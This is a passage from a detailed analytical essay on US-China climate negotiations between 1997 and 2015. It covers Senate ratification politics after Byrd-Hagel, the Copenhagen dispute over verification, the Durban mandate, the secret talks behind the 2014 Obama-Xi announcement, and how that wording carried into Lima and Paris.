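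There are good reasons to doubt that they would have. Hovi and colleagues write that at least 67 senators would have had to change their minds about the treaty. The true minimum is 62, because five had not voted on the Byrd-Hagel Resolution, but that is still a very large number. A deal with China could have won over many of them at once, but not those who, like James Inhofe, would have opposed the treaty anyway. Nobody reliably counted these senators, and 34 would have been enough to defeat the treaty.

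Bang, Hovi and Sprinz also found, in *US presidents and the failure to ratify multilateral environmental agreements* (2012), that between 1989 and 2011 presidents signed 11 major environmental agreements that the United States did not ratify. The Senate's 1997 condition applied only to climate agreements, so it cannot explain the others. One of these was the Stockholm Convention on toxic chemicals, which the United States signed in 2001. To carry it out, Congress would have had to amend its laws on pesticides and industrial chemicals, and senators were reluctant to give the Environmental Protection Agency the new powers involved.

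Before 1990, American environmental laws were usually stricter than those of other countries, so a new treaty required little change at home. Later treaties often needed controversial new laws. These must pass both houses of Congress, and in the Senate they usually need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, which blocks a bill by prolonging debate. Bang and colleagues point out that senators from states such as Wyoming and Ohio are likely to oppose any treaty that puts a price on carbon, regardless of party. An agreement that also bound China would still have put a price on carbon, so these senators would probably have opposed it too.

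An American president has little to lose by signing a treaty that may not be ratified. A prime minister who cannot get a treaty through parliament may lose office, but a president serves a fixed term and can sign to please voters or foreign governments, or to set a goal for a successor. This helps explain why the United States signs treaties it does not ratify. Other governments therefore learned little from the American signature in 1998 about whether the United States would join.

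Bush's decisions also suggest that China's exemption was not his only reason for rejecting Kyoto. The exemption was a reason to reject the protocol, but a weaker reason to abandon the limits he had promised on carbon dioxide at home, since he had offered those without asking anything of China. The cost of the limits to American energy producers and consumers better explains why he abandoned them, and cost would also have been a reason to reject Kyoto.

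The Senate's condition was therefore enough to keep the United States out of the treaty as written. Clinton would not submit it to the Senate until the condition was met, and Byrd, who accepted the science and wanted a treaty, would not vote for this one. But domestic opposition and the two-thirds rule might well have stopped even a version that bound China.

### How much free riding explains

The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger go further in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), arguing that fear of free riding explains little of what governments do about the climate. They think climate policy depends mainly on the struggle within each country between those who would gain from it and those who would lose. On this account, governments adopt climate policies when the supporters win, whatever other countries do, and otherwise justify inaction.

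The European Union, Japan, Canada and New Zealand all ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002, when they knew that neither the United States nor China would have an emissions limit. This is some evidence that fear of free riding did not govern their decisions, because if it had, the American exit should have given them an excuse to leave too.

But ratifying a treaty is much easier than cutting emissions, and a government can free ride by joining and then doing little. Canada ratified, missed its target by a wide margin and announced its withdrawal in 2011, when its environment minister complained that Kyoto did not cover the United States or China. Governments' indifference to one another's policies is also hard to use as evidence that only domestic politics mattered, because a free rider too would keep its policy the same when other countries changed theirs.

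The two accounts are also hard to tell apart in the Senate. A senator who feared that steelmaking would move to China would have demanded emissions limits for China in much the same terms as one who wanted to protect coal mines and needed a respectable argument. Only a Chinese offer to accept limits could have shown which senators meant what they said, and China made no such offer in the Kyoto years.

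Surveys suggest that the public, unlike the Senate, did not insist on a matching effort from other countries before its own country acted. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014), Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz studied opinion in the United States and 25 other countries and found little enthusiasm for a policy of using less fossil fuel if, and only if, other countries did the same. People were more willing to punish countries that polluted, through economic sanctions or public criticism, especially if those countries were breaking a treaty.

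*Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (2013) reports an experiment in which Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve asked people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States which of two imaginary climate agreements they preferred, with the features of each varied at random. Support rose when more countries took part and fell when the agreement cost households more. People may prefer a treaty that includes other countries and still want their own country to act regardless of what others do.

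Neither survey measured opinion in 1997, and respondents faced no consequences for their answers. Both surveys also sampled the general public, while the groups lobbying the Senate that year were unions, manufacturers and farm groups with jobs and money at stake. A senator from a coal state had more to fear from those groups than from voters who mildly preferred to have China in the treaty.

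## From Bali to Durban: the search for one agreement covering both countries, 2007–2012

In June 2007, a Dutch government agency announced that China had overtaken the United States as the largest emitter of carbon dioxide. Its estimates for 2006, reported in Mongabay's *China surpasses the U.S. in CO2 emissions* (2007), were about 6,200 million tonnes for China and 5,800 million for the United States. In 2005, China had been 2% behind. Chuck Hagel had told the Senate in 1997 to expect China to take the lead by 2015, and even in 2007 most observers had thought this was several years away, according to China Dialogue's *China passes US as world's biggest CO2 emitter*.

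PBL's update a year later, *Global CO2 emissions*, put China's emissions 8% above those of the United States in 2006 and 14% above in 2007. Chinese energy statistics were less reliable than those of rich countries, and PBL thought its estimate for China could be wrong by about 10%. China may therefore not have overtaken the United States until 2007, but that was still well before the date Hagel had forecast.

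In 2007 the United States emitted 19.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person, compared with 5.1 in China, but China produced 24% of the world total. If each person in China had emitted as much as the average American, China's emissions alone would have equaled about 90% of the actual world total. This calculation supports both sides' arguments, since it shows how little each Chinese person emitted and why the rest of the world could not ignore China's growth.

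China's premier, Wen Jiabao, told the Copenhagen climate conference that developed countries had produced 80% of all carbon dioxide emissions since the Industrial Revolution (Wen, 2009, *Build Consensus and Strengthen Cooperation To Advance the Historical Process*). He described the emissions of developing countries as mainly "survival emissions and international transfer emissions", the second apparently meaning those from making goods for foreign customers. American senators had feared in 1997 that factories would move to China. Wen argued that China should not be blamed for what such factories emitted.

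American negotiators focused on future emissions instead. "Emissions are emissions," Todd Stern, Barack Obama's special envoy for climate change, told reporters, according to Scientific American's *Copenhagen*. He cited forecasts that developing countries would account for 97% of the growth in emissions up to 2030, and China for about half of it.

### Bali and the American terms

Since 2005, the parties to Kyoto had been negotiating a second round of targets for rich countries, without the United States. In Bali in December 2007, governments opened another set of talks, which included the United States and developing countries and was due to finish in 2009. The Bali Action Plan set the terms for these talks. In the text reproduced by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, developed countries were to consider "commitments or actions", including numerical targets. Developing countries were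 to consider only "nationally appropriate mitigation actions" (actions to limit emissions), with outside support. The plan still covered the two groups in separate paragraphs, but it put developing countries' emissions on the agenda, whereas the Berlin Mandate had ruled out new commitments for them in advance.

Stern took over the American side of these talks in early 2009. He had coordinated climate policy in Bill Clinton's White House after Kyoto, and he described both periods in an interview, Georgetown University's *Todd Stern* (2019). He called Kyoto's division between developed and developing countries a "firewall" and objected most to its lack of an end date. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, had given developing countries much the same duties as rich ones after a ten-year delay.

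Stern also doubted that the firewall was the only reason Kyoto failed. He said there had been "tons of opposition" in Congress to any climate agreement, and that a Senate with 67 Democrats might well have approved Kyoto even with China exempt. He worked for Democrats and had a reason to blame Republicans, but his account is consistent with the other evidence that a Chinese commitment might not have been enough to win Senate approval.

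The Senate's condition nevertheless shaped Stern's terms for a new agreement. The United States would accept different kinds of target for the two countries, but not binding rules for itself and voluntary ones for China. A mature economy could cut its emissions outright, he reasoned, while one growing at 9% or 10% a year could only keep them below what they would otherwise have been. This was close to what Robert Byrd had asked for in 1997, but far from Trent Lott's demand for the same regulations at the same time.

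American critics held Obama to a stricter reading of the Byrd-Hagel Resolution. In *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen*, written for the Heritage Foundation, Ben Lieberman (2009) argued that the resolution was "still U.S. policy today", although it had never been binding. He also cited its condition that a treaty must not seriously harm the US economy. The House of Representatives had narrowly passed a bill to cut emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020, and Heritage estimated that it would cost $393 billion a year in lost output. Lieberman wrote that any treaty strong enough to reduce emissions would need similar targets and would "certainly violate Byrd-Hagel", which implies that it would do so even if China also made commitments.

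### What each side brought to Copenhagen

In the autumn of 2009, the Danish hosts of that December's Copenhagen conference concluded that they could not get the binding treaty that was widely expected. Developing countries would not accept legal commitments, and the United States would not accept them unless China and the others did. The Danes proposed that leaders make political commitments first and continue to work on a treaty.

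Obama offered a cut in the range of 17% below 2005 levels by 2020, matching the House bill. China's negotiator Su Wei recalculated this from 1990, the usual base year, and got a cut of 1%, which he said could hardly be called "remarkable or notable". American officials said the right figure was about 6%. Even that was less than the 7% cut Clinton's negotiators had accepted at Kyoto, and the deadline was at least eight years later.

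China offered to cut its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 40–45% between 2005 and 2020. If its economy tripled over those years, its emissions could still rise by 65% to 80%. Wen said the target would take "tremendous efforts", though by his own figures China had already cut emissions per unit of output by 46% between 1990 and 2005.

Wen called the target voluntary, said that China had not "linked it to the target of any other country", and promised to stand by it whatever the conference decided. Obama made a similar promise in his Remarks at a Plenary Session of the United Nations Climate Change Conference (2009), saying that America would continue to cut emissions "no matter what happens here in Copenhagen". Neither leader made his emissions target depend on the other's, but the United States would not be legally bound unless China was.

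The two countries also quarrelled about money. Stern said he did not expect American public funds to go to China, which held $2 trillion in reserves, and he rejected any idea of reparations for past emissions. He Yafei, China's vice foreign minister, said that Stern lacked common sense or was "extremely irresponsible". His colleague Yu Qingtai framed China's grievance as a matter of an equal right to emit, in remarks collected in Dialogue Earth's *Chinese negotiators' voices*. Yu said that developing countries' share of the atmosphere was "under occupation" and "we want it back".

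### The dispute over checking

The hardest issue between the two governments was whether outsiders could examine China's reports on its own emissions. Stern (2018) recalled in *The future of the Paris climate regime* that when he began meeting members of Congress in early 2009, they told him they would doubt that China was keeping its promises unless there were strong checks. They had some reason to worry about the data. Researchers cited by PBL put the uncertainty in emission estimates at 2–3% for the United States and as much as 15–20% for China, though PBL thought the Chinese figure relied on unusually poor statistics from the late 1990s. An emissions target per unit of economic output is also harder to check than an absolute one, because checking it requires accurate economic statistics as well as accurate emissions data.

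China answered that its voluntary target was its own business, and that the target would be mandatory under Chinese planning and supervised through Chinese law and public opinion. According to *Foreign Minister Yang Jiechi On Premier Wen Jiabao's Participation*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the foreign minister listed international verification among the "unreasonable demands" on China. He objected equally to linking the target to rich countries' aid for poor ones. China was, however, willing to publish more information and discuss it with others.

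On 17 December, Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, announced that the United States would help to raise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. Obama told the conference the next day that this applied "if—and only if" there was a broader accord, including a way to review whether countries kept their commitments. He said such a review need not "infringe upon sovereignty", but an agreement without one would be "a hollow victory". The offer put indirect pressure on China, which valued the support of the poorer countries that most wanted the money.

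By then relations were poor. About 30 leaders had met late on 17 December to rescue the talks, and Stern complained that China had sent "a bureaucrat". According to Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries' interests, Wen later said he had been shocked to hear of the meeting because nobody had told him China was invited.

The two governments settled the matter on the evening of 18 December, in a room where Wen was meeting the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa. According to Stern, the Americans had trouble finding Wen and walked in unannounced. China Daily's *Premier Wen's 60 hours in Copenhagen* (2009) says instead that Obama had an appointment with Wen and stopped at the door to ask whether he should wait, and that Wen politely invited him in. In both accounts, the leaders agreed on the crucial wording there. Stern said the meeting took 45 minutes to an hour,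 while aides in the corner tried to find the right wording.

China agreed to list its target in an international document, when previously it might have issued only what Stern called "a press release domestically". It also agreed to open its reports to "international consultations and analysis". The UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord* (2009) required the guidelines for this process to "ensure that national sovereignty is respected".

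The Accord used the word "verification" at international level only for rich countries' targets and for projects in developing countries that sought foreign support. China would do its own verification of the actions it paid for and report the results every two years. Other governments could then analyse the report and ask about it. Obama compared this to reviews at the World Trade Organization. If he claimed to be cutting emissions through new mileage standards for cars, he said, others could ask whether the standards were in effect. He added that satellites could show much of the rest, according to the White House's *President Obama at Copenhagen Climate Change Conference* (2009).

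Each side could therefore claim to have won. The Americans had established that outsiders would look at China's reports, and China had avoided an outside judgement on whether it had met its target. Over the next two years, negotiators wrote the detailed procedures and kept separate tracks for rich and developing countries. Rich countries' reports went through a "technical review" and an assessment by other governments, which could end in formal conclusions. Developing countries' reports went through a "technical analysis" and a "facilitative sharing of views", which produced only an expert report and a record of the session. Stern called the second track more lenient, and he reopened the question before Paris.

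### Pledges in place of negotiated targets

At Kyoto, governments had negotiated one another's emissions targets and written them into a treaty. The Copenhagen Accord instead had two blank tables at the back, one for rich countries' targets and one for developing countries' actions. Each government was to fill in its own line by 31 January 2010. More than 80 countries, including all the major economies, offered numerical pledges for 2020. Because several countries objected to the Accord, the full conference took note of it rather than adopting it. A year after Copenhagen, governments meeting in Cancún brought the Accord's main elements, including the pledges, into the UN process.

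This arrangement made the Senate's 1997 demand much easier to meet, as a comparison with China's pledge shows.

| What the resolution required of developing countries | China's pledge for 2020 |
|---|---|
| New commitments | Yes |
| Specific | Yes, 40–45% per unit of output |
| Scheduled | Yes, by 2020 |
| To limit or reduce emissions | Doubtful, as emissions could grow with the economy |
| Within the same compliance period | Yes, the same end date as the American pledge |
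| Mandated by the agreement | No |

China had refused for more than a decade to let others set a limit for it. It could enter its own target without giving up that principle, and could still call the target voluntary. The United States could point to a Chinese target with a date, listed beside its own. It could also choose a target it thought Congress would accept, which helped with the Byrd-Hagel condition on economic harm.

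The last row mattered less than it would have in 1997, because the Senate's condition applied only to agreements that bound rich countries. Rich countries "commit" to their targets under the Accord, but Obama said that the United States would "not be legally bound by anything that took place here today". On that reading, the Accord did not trigger the Senate's condition. *The Foreign Service Journal (2017)* later cited "domestic U.S. politics" as the reason the United States preferred targets that countries set themselves.

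In return, governments gave up legally binding targets and bargaining over whether the targets were high enough. Obama admitted that the pledges would not be sufficient. A country that feared free riding could see more of what others were doing but had no remedy if they did too little. The American pledge was also uncertain, since Obama had offered it "in line with final legislation", and the Senate never passed the bill.

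Stern argued that binding targets with penalties were never available, because too many countries would have refused them, and that countries which did accept them would have promised less for fear of falling short. Obama said that Kyoto was legally binding and "everybody still fell short anyway". His verdict was premature, since Kyoto's first period had three years left to run, though Canada soon showed that a country could abandon a binding target. The Republican senator Lindsey Graham credited the Accord with "some transparency that we don't have today", according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Copenhagen viewed from afar*. Conservative senators still doubted that developing countries were serious.

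### Durban

Kyoto's targets were due to expire at the end of 2012, so governments had to return to the question of a treaty when they met in Durban in late 2011. Most developing countries insisted on a second round of Kyoto targets. Japan, Russia and Canada refused to join one because only rich countries would have targets. The European Union would join only if talks began on a binding agreement that included all the major economies. The United States insisted that any such agreement include commitments from the large developing countries, and China and India appeared to accept this for the first time, according to *Outcomes of the U.N. Climate Change Conference in Durban, South Africa* (2011), by the American climate policy institute C2ES.

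The delegates reached agreement in a huddle on the conference floor at about three in the morning, nearly 30 hours after the scheduled close. They would negotiate "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force" by 2015, to take effect from 2020. An earlier draft had the words "a legal outcome", which the European Union feared could mean a non-binding decision. "An agreed outcome with legal force" sounded firmer, but it was not an established legal term.

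The new agreement would be "applicable to all Parties", and the delegates left out the phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities". Diplomats told Third World Network's *Durban Update No. 25* (2011) that the Americans had been especially adamant about leaving it out. C2ES considered the omission a major concession, because developing countries had long used the phrase to resist stronger commitments.

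The Durban mandate dropped the Berlin Mandate's exemption for developing countries, but it left open whether their commitments would have the same form, content or legal force as those of rich countries. An agreement that applied to all parties could still give them very different duties, as the Climate Convention did. The new agreement was also to be "under the Convention", so China could still appeal to the Convention's principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. The mandate did not require developing countries to accept specific or dated limits, which the Senate had called for in 1997.

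## How the joint announcement of November 2014 was made

The American and Chinese governments struck their Copenhagen deal in under an hour in a crowded room, but their next one took about nine months of private talks and followed a year of smaller agreements. John Kerry, who had managed half of the Senate's debate time on the Byrd-Hagel Resolution in 1997, became secretary of state in early 2013 and wanted closer contact with China on climate. The two countries set up a working group on practical matters such as vehicles, electricity grids and industrial boilers. Their annual ministerial meeting gave the group a deadline for announcing something new.

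In June 2013, Barack Obama met China's new president, Xi Jinping, at Sunnylands, an estate in California. Todd Stern and his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, had spent the preceding weeks negotiating a short text on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), powerful greenhouse gases used in air conditioners. The presidents agreed to phase down HFCs through the Montreal Protocol. That treaty already gave developing countries later deadlines, which probably made the agreement easier for China to accept.

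Stern and Xie knew each other well by then. According to the University of Chicago, Stern's 2024 memoir, *Landing the Paris Climate Agreement*, describes Xie at Copenhagen, red in the face and jabbing the air as he objected to the compromise on checking. Obama asked what Xie was saying, and Premier Wen Jiabao replied, "Not important." But when Xie told Stern that year that China could not agree to halve emissions by 2050, Stern promised not to push him on it. Xie cited that conversation for years afterwards as an example of how they worked together.

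### From a staff idea to a presidential letter

In January 2014, Kerry asked Stern what they should do next. Someone on Stern's team suggested that the two presidents announce their targets for the Paris agreement together when Obama visited Beijing in November for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Stern told Georgetown University that he liked the idea but doubted that China, with its ties to other developing countries, would want to "walk down the aisle with the U.S."

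Jeff Goodell's *How a deal was sealed* gives the most detailed account of what followed, based largely on interviews with Stern and John Podesta, Obama's climate adviser. In February, Stern phoned Xie from Seoul, and a few days later Kerry raised the idea with Xi in Beijing. Stern remembered the Chinese as open to it, while Podesta recalled that they found it interesting but "were not eager to pursue it".

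In March, Obama wrote privately to Xi about climate, North Korea and the South China Sea. Podesta summarised the letter's climate message as "This could be meaningful, if we both make serious post-2020 contributions." In July, American and Chinese officials spent a full day in Beijing going through the costs of different levels of cuts. The Chinese said a deal might be possible, but not until 2015. Stern still did not know whether China would offer a limit on carbon, a limit on coal or a quota for renewable energy.

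Obama sent a second letter in early September, this time two pages focused on the November visit. Xi did not attend the UN climate summit in New York later that month, which some observers took as a bad sign. He sent Vice Premier Zhang Gaoli, who asked to see Obama and told him that Xi wanted to make the announcement in Beijing.

Xie gave a different account to the Chinese magazine Caixin three days after the announcement. He said preparations had gone on for some time, but the first step he described was Zhang's visit, when China proposed a joint statement, according to Dialogue Earth's *Climate targets will drive sustainable development, says China's chief climate negotiator*. He did not mention Obama's letters. The American account is more convincing on who made the first approach, because it gives dates and names for the seven months before September. In Xie's version, China acted first,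 which suited a government that did not want to be seen answering an American request.

### The last bargaining

The Chinese did not propose numbers until the last week of October, when Podesta and Stern were in Beijing. They offered to stop the growth of their carbon dioxide emissions by about 2030. The Americans wanted an earlier date, but were told that the Communist Party's highest decision-making body, the Standing Committee, had already approved 2030.

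Podesta and Stern feared that critics at home would say China had a licence to pollute for 16 years. The Chinese had mentioned an internal goal of getting 20% of their energy from non-fossil sources by 2030, and the Americans pressed them to publish it. The Chinese hesitated. They also wanted wording that the Americans could not accept on the different duties of rich and poor countries. Obama left for Beijing without a deal, and Podesta recalled that "we could still walk away."

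In the final exchange, China agreed to publish the 20% goal and to say that it would try to peak earlier. In return, it got language on differentiation, which negotiators used again before Paris. Goodell reported that the two sides settled the last details the day before the summit began, while Xie said the text was not final until the day of the announcement, 12 November.

The participants also differ on how far the targets were open to negotiation. In Dialogue Earth's translation, Xie said that each country would decide its own target from the start, "which put both sides at ease". In ChinaFile's English version, *Clearing the Air With a Sino-U.S. Climate Pact*, he said instead that the two countries "worked together to help each other reach targets". *Anticipating COP 21, The US-China announcement on climate change* (2015), a survey of Chinese commentary, supports the first reading.

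That reading mostly fits Goodell's account. The Americans failed to move the 2030 date, and the 20% goal existed before they asked for it, so their bargaining seems to have changed what China would say in public more than what it planned to do. Goodell reports no Chinese attempt to change the American number.

### Two pledges in different units

In their *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014), the two presidents announced "their respective post-2020 actions".

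| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions pledge | Cut emissions to 26–28% below the 2005 level, with best efforts to reach 28% | Stop the growth of carbon dioxide emissions, with best efforts to do so early |
| Date | 2025 | Around 2030 |
| Gases covered | All greenhouse gases | Carbon dioxide |
| Emissions at that date | 72–74% of the 2005 level | Not stated |
| Energy pledge | None | About 20% of primary energy from non-fossil sources by 2030 |

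Nobody could work out from the text how much China would emit. American carbon dioxide emissions were about 5.8 billion tonnes in 2006, so a 28% cut from that level would be about 1.6 billion tonnes. China could keep its promise by peaking at 10 billion tonnes or at 12 billion, a difference larger than the whole American cut.

The energy pledge does not settle the matter either. Non-fossil sources supplied about 10% of China's energy in 2014. If its total energy use grew by 40% by 2030, China would need nearly three times as much non-fossil energy to reach a 20% share, yet it could still burn about 24% more fossil fuel. "Non-fossil" also includes nuclear and hydroelectric power, which some news reports missed when they described the pledge as a renewable energy target.

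According to the White House's *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation*, China would still have to build 800 to 1,000 gigawatts of new generating capacity, close to the entire capacity of the United States. The American target meant cutting emissions by 2.3–2.8% a year between 2020 and 2025, about twice the 1.2% a year planned for 2005–2020.

### Had China promised anything new?

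Critics said, with some evidence, that China had only announced what it expected to happen anyway. Several Chinese research institutes had forecast when emissions would peak, and Xie said that their dates ranged from 2025 to 2035, with 2040 as the worst case if the government took no special measures. The government drew on these studies and chose 2030, the middle of the main range.

Western and joint studies gave a more favourable picture.

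- C2ES (2015) compared five forecasts. With new policies, China's emissions levelled off at about 10 billion tonnes around 2030. Without them, emissions that year were between 11.7 and 16.5 billion tonnes and still rising.
- Zhang, Karplus and colleagues (2014), in *Carbon emissions in China*, modelled the effect of recently announced policies and found that they would bring the peak about ten years earlier than an extension of existing ones.
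- Researchers at Berkeley Lab, an American government laboratory, cited studies with peaks of 12 to 15 billion tonnes in 2038–2040 under baseline assumptions, and 10 to 11 billion in 2025–2030 under ambitious ones.

The disagreement is largely about what counts as "expected". Michael Levi pointed out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the U.S.-China Climate Deal* that forecasts of a 2030 peak typically assumed policies China had not yet adopted. If analysts treat those policies as already expected, a Chinese announcement of them can never count as new.

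Levi thought the 20% energy goal was the bigger departure, since American and international forecasts put the share at only 13% to 15% by 2030 under current policies. Berkeley Lab saw it as less of a departure, noting that several studies projected 20% if existing efforts continued, while more ambitious scenarios projected 25% to 30%.

China had therefore promised more than its existing policies would deliver, but perhaps little more than its leaders already intended. The American pledge drew a similar complaint. Fortune (2014) called it "basically a recap" of existing regulations on vehicles and power plants, and a Chinese commentary in Dialogue Earth called it "quite conservative". Levi disagreed, because the policies then under way did not add up to a 26% cut. He considered the target a real stretch without new legislation from Congress, which could have made it much easier to meet.

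### Why each government moved

Air pollution gave China a reason to burn less coal whatever the United States did. One study had linked the pollution to 1.2 million premature deaths in China in 2010. Max Baucus, who had spoken in the Senate's 1997 debate and was now ambassador in Beijing, warned that the Chinese government would have "a social revolt on their hands" if it did not deal with the pollution. American negotiators argued that cutting carbon would clean the air and help keep the country stable.

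Xie said pressure at home mattered more than pressure from abroad. He wanted the targets to force changes in an economy that relied too heavily on investment and natural resources, even though he expected growth to slow. Experts on a panel also cited energy security and the prospect of new industries as motives, according to WRI's *China Is Raising Its Climate Ambition, Experts Say*. Xie had a diplomatic reason to stress domestic motives, since China had always refused to let outsiders set its targets, but smog and overcapacity in heavy industry were real problems.

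These motives explain why China wanted to limit coal, but not why it announced its limits beside an American president. That was a considerable change for a government that had guarded its independence on climate policy. Levi said he would be shocked if China's own climate negotiators were happy with it. He thought Xi wanted one piece of good news in a tense relationship, and an international promise he could use against opponents of reform at home. Xi was also hosting the summit, and a joint announcement showed him dealing with the United States as an equal. Inside Energy & Environment (2014) judged that within China this equal standing mattered more than the climate policy itself.

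Obama's position was almost the reverse. The Senate had failed to pass his climate bill in 2010, and he had no prospect of passing another. After his re-election he turned to powers he already had, and in June 2014 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed the Clean Power Plan, which would cut power plant emissions to 30% below 2005 levels by 2030. Obama wanted climate policy to be part of his legacy, and Podesta called the power plant rules "our line in the sand".

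The plan also helped American negotiators in Beijing. China had long said that rich countries should act first, and the negotiators could now point to an American rule that did not depend on China acting. But they knew that American cuts would achieve little alone, and they expected other developing countries to follow if China moved. They wanted an announcement in 2014 so that they would have a year to influence the Paris talks.

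Secrecy protected both presidents during the talks. If the talks failed, neither would have to explain a public defeat, and opponents had no draft to attack. NewsChina's *Cooler Relations (I)* quotes Stern calling it "essentially a secret negotiation", and he said elsewhere that the surprise made the announcement more powerful. Because they announced together, neither leader appeared to have given way first. Obama could tell Americans that China was acting, and Xi could tell Chinese audiences that their country had chosen its own target.

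The drawback was that Obama had not prepared Congress. He had not sought the Senate's advice or consent, and he published few details of how he would meet the target.

### The reaction in Washington

Republicans had won control of the Senate a week earlier. Their leader, Mitch McConnell of Kentucky, said the deal "requires the Chinese to do nothing at all for 16 years" while American regulations were "creating havoc" in his state. The Los Angeles Times' *McConnell 'distressed' at U.S.-China climate pact, signaling fight* (2014) reported that James Inhofe, a longtime opponent of climate treaties, called the deal a "nonbinding charade". The columnist Charles Krauthammer called it the most one-sided deal since the sale of Manhattan for $24.

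Louis Jacobson (2014) of the fact-checking site PolitiFact rated McConnell's claim "Mostly False". One law professor told him that China could in theory shut enough plants on the last day of 2029 to meet the emissions target. Other experts said that no government would do this to its economy, and that China could not build the energy supply for the 20% goal overnight.

McConnell's office objected that the announcement stated only intentions, with no penalties or interim benchmarks. This was a better argument than McConnell's own, but it applied equally to the American pledge. The rules that worried Kentuckians came from the Environmental Protection Agency, which had proposed them five months before the announcement, and they would have remained even if Xi had announced nothing.

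Democrats thought they had removed their opponents' main excuse. Barbara Boxer of California said Congress no longer had a reason to block action, since China had agreed to limit its emissions. McConnell had told voters that year that the United States would be foolish to hold back its economy if countries like China did not do the same. After China made its offer, he and Inhofe still opposed the deal.

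This is evidence that China's inaction had not been their only objection, but it is not conclusive. China's offer was voluntary, which fell short of what the Senate had asked for in 1997, so a senator who sincerely wanted China to accept a binding limit could still have said no.

A year later, after reports that China had burned 17% more coal than previously believed, McConnell said the Chinese government was "already backing away from its commitment", according to the Washington Examiner's *McConnell*. The revised figures covered past coal use, so they did not break China's promise about 2030. But they showed how hard the pledge was to judge, because it gave a date for emissions to peak but no level, and China's statistics could change by that much.

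### Was either pledge conditional on the other?

Neither pledge was formally conditional. Each government wrote that it "intends" to meet its own target, and no clause released either government if the other missed its target. At their press conference, Xi said they had "jointly announced our respective post-2020 targets". Obama called the result "a historic agreement", but he also presented the American target as one the United States had set for itself (The White House, *Remarks by President Obama and President Xi Jinping in Joint Press Conference*). WRI's account of the expert panel describes China's targets as "not conditional on action or aid from other countries".

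The announcement was informally conditional on what each country offered. Stern said both sides understood that each had to be "adequately comfortable" with the other's proposal. If either country had offered too little to be credible, the other's president would not have taken part. This resembles a condition on joining, but it gave neither country any leverage over the other after the announcement on 12 November.

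Each country still had to deal with its own politics. Xie said that China would write its targets into its five-year plans, which its legislature approves and which are binding under Chinese law. Obama's target depended on regulations that courts could strike down and a successor could repeal. David Victor, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told Goodell that it was not yet clear whether this was "an Obama climate agreement or a US climate agreement".

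## From the joint announcement to the Paris text, 2014–2015

The Paris Agreement includes the wording on differentiation that the two governments settled just before the Beijing summit. Obama and Xi said they wanted a 2015 agreement that reflected "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities, in light of different national circumstances". The words before the comma came from the Climate Convention, and the rest were new.

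Each side could use the addition. Developing countries had long tied the principle to the Convention's fixed lists of countries, but national circumstances change, so the Americans could argue that China's duties should grow with its economy. China kept the principle and could still cite its circumstances to justify peaking its emissions in 2030 while the United States cut its own. The United States had proposed in 2013 that countries define their own contributions in view of their "national circumstances", but China had now agreed to attach those words to the principle it valued most.

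### Lima, December 2014

Governments met in Lima from 1 to 14 December 2014, less than three weeks after the announcement. China negotiated as a member of the Like-Minded Developing Countries, a bloc that also included India. The bloc wanted the new agreement to respect the division between Annex I countries and the rest, and told the Peruvian minister chairing the conference that its main concern was the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, according to Third World Network (2014).

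The Lima decision, in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twentieth session* (2014), used the Beijing wording, including the six added words. Third World Network noted that the United States had already accepted this wording in the joint announcement and that China belonged to the bloc demanding the principle. Neither country could easily object to wording its president had approved a month earlier.

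The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wrote that negotiators had used the announcement's language in the Lima text "to overcome a major negotiating roadblock". The think tank had a reason to credit the announcement, because its founder, John Podesta, had helped to negotiate it. Third World Network, which had no such reason, also noticed that the wording of the two texts matched.

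Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister who would chair the Paris conference, called the new wording "dramatic, new and very useful", as Climate Home News reported from the closing press conference. The South Centre's *Highlights of the Lima Decision on the Durban Platform* placed more emphasis on the older half of the sentence and on the commitment that the 2015 agreement would reflect the principle.

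In Lima, governments also set out how countries should submit their pledges, known as "intended nationally determined contributions". They repeated their 2013 Warsaw invitation for every country to file one, by March 2015 if it was ready. Each pledge was to go beyond what the country was already doing. Under the decision, a country "may" include its base year, its methods and why it thought its pledge was fair, but none of this was required. UN officials would add up the effect of all pledges filed by 1 October, but nobody would formally judge individual pledges before Paris. The decision left open whether the pledges would be legally binding.

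### The joint statement of September 2015

During Xi's visit to Washington, on September 25, 2015, the two presidents issued a longer statement, reproduced in the USC US-China Institute's *U.S.-China Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change* (2015). In it they also described the treaty they wanted, whereas in 2014 they had mostly described their own targets.

They repeated the Beijing sentence on differentiation and added that differentiation should appear "in relevant elements of the agreement in an appropriate manner". The wording was vague, but it suggested that negotiators could decide separately how far countries' duties should differ on emissions, money and reporting. The Like-Minded Developing Countries, by contrast, wanted a line between rich and poor countries in every part of the treaty, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Paris Climate Agreement*.

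The presidents also returned to verification, which had nearly ended the Copenhagen talks. After Copenhagen, rich and developing countries had reported under separate procedures. Obama and Xi now supported one "enhanced transparency system", with flexibility for "those developing countries that need it in light of their capacities". Being outside Annex I would therefore not be enough to qualify a country for lighter treatment; it would also have to need that treatment because of limited capacity. The presidents did not say who would decide which countries needed it.

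On finance, the two countries recalled the rich countries' $100 billion goal and encouraged support from "other countries willing to do so", which allowed China to contribute without accepting the duties of a donor country. China announced a fund of ¥20 billion, about $3.1 billion, to help other developing countries, slightly more than the $3 billion the United States had pledged to the UN's Green Climate Fund.

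| Wording in the bilateral statement | Date | Where it appears in Paris | How close is the match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in light of different national circumstances" | November 2014 | Articles 2.2 and 4.3 | Almost word for word |
| Flexibility for developing countries "that need it in light of their capacities" | September 2015 | Article 13.2 | Almost word for word |
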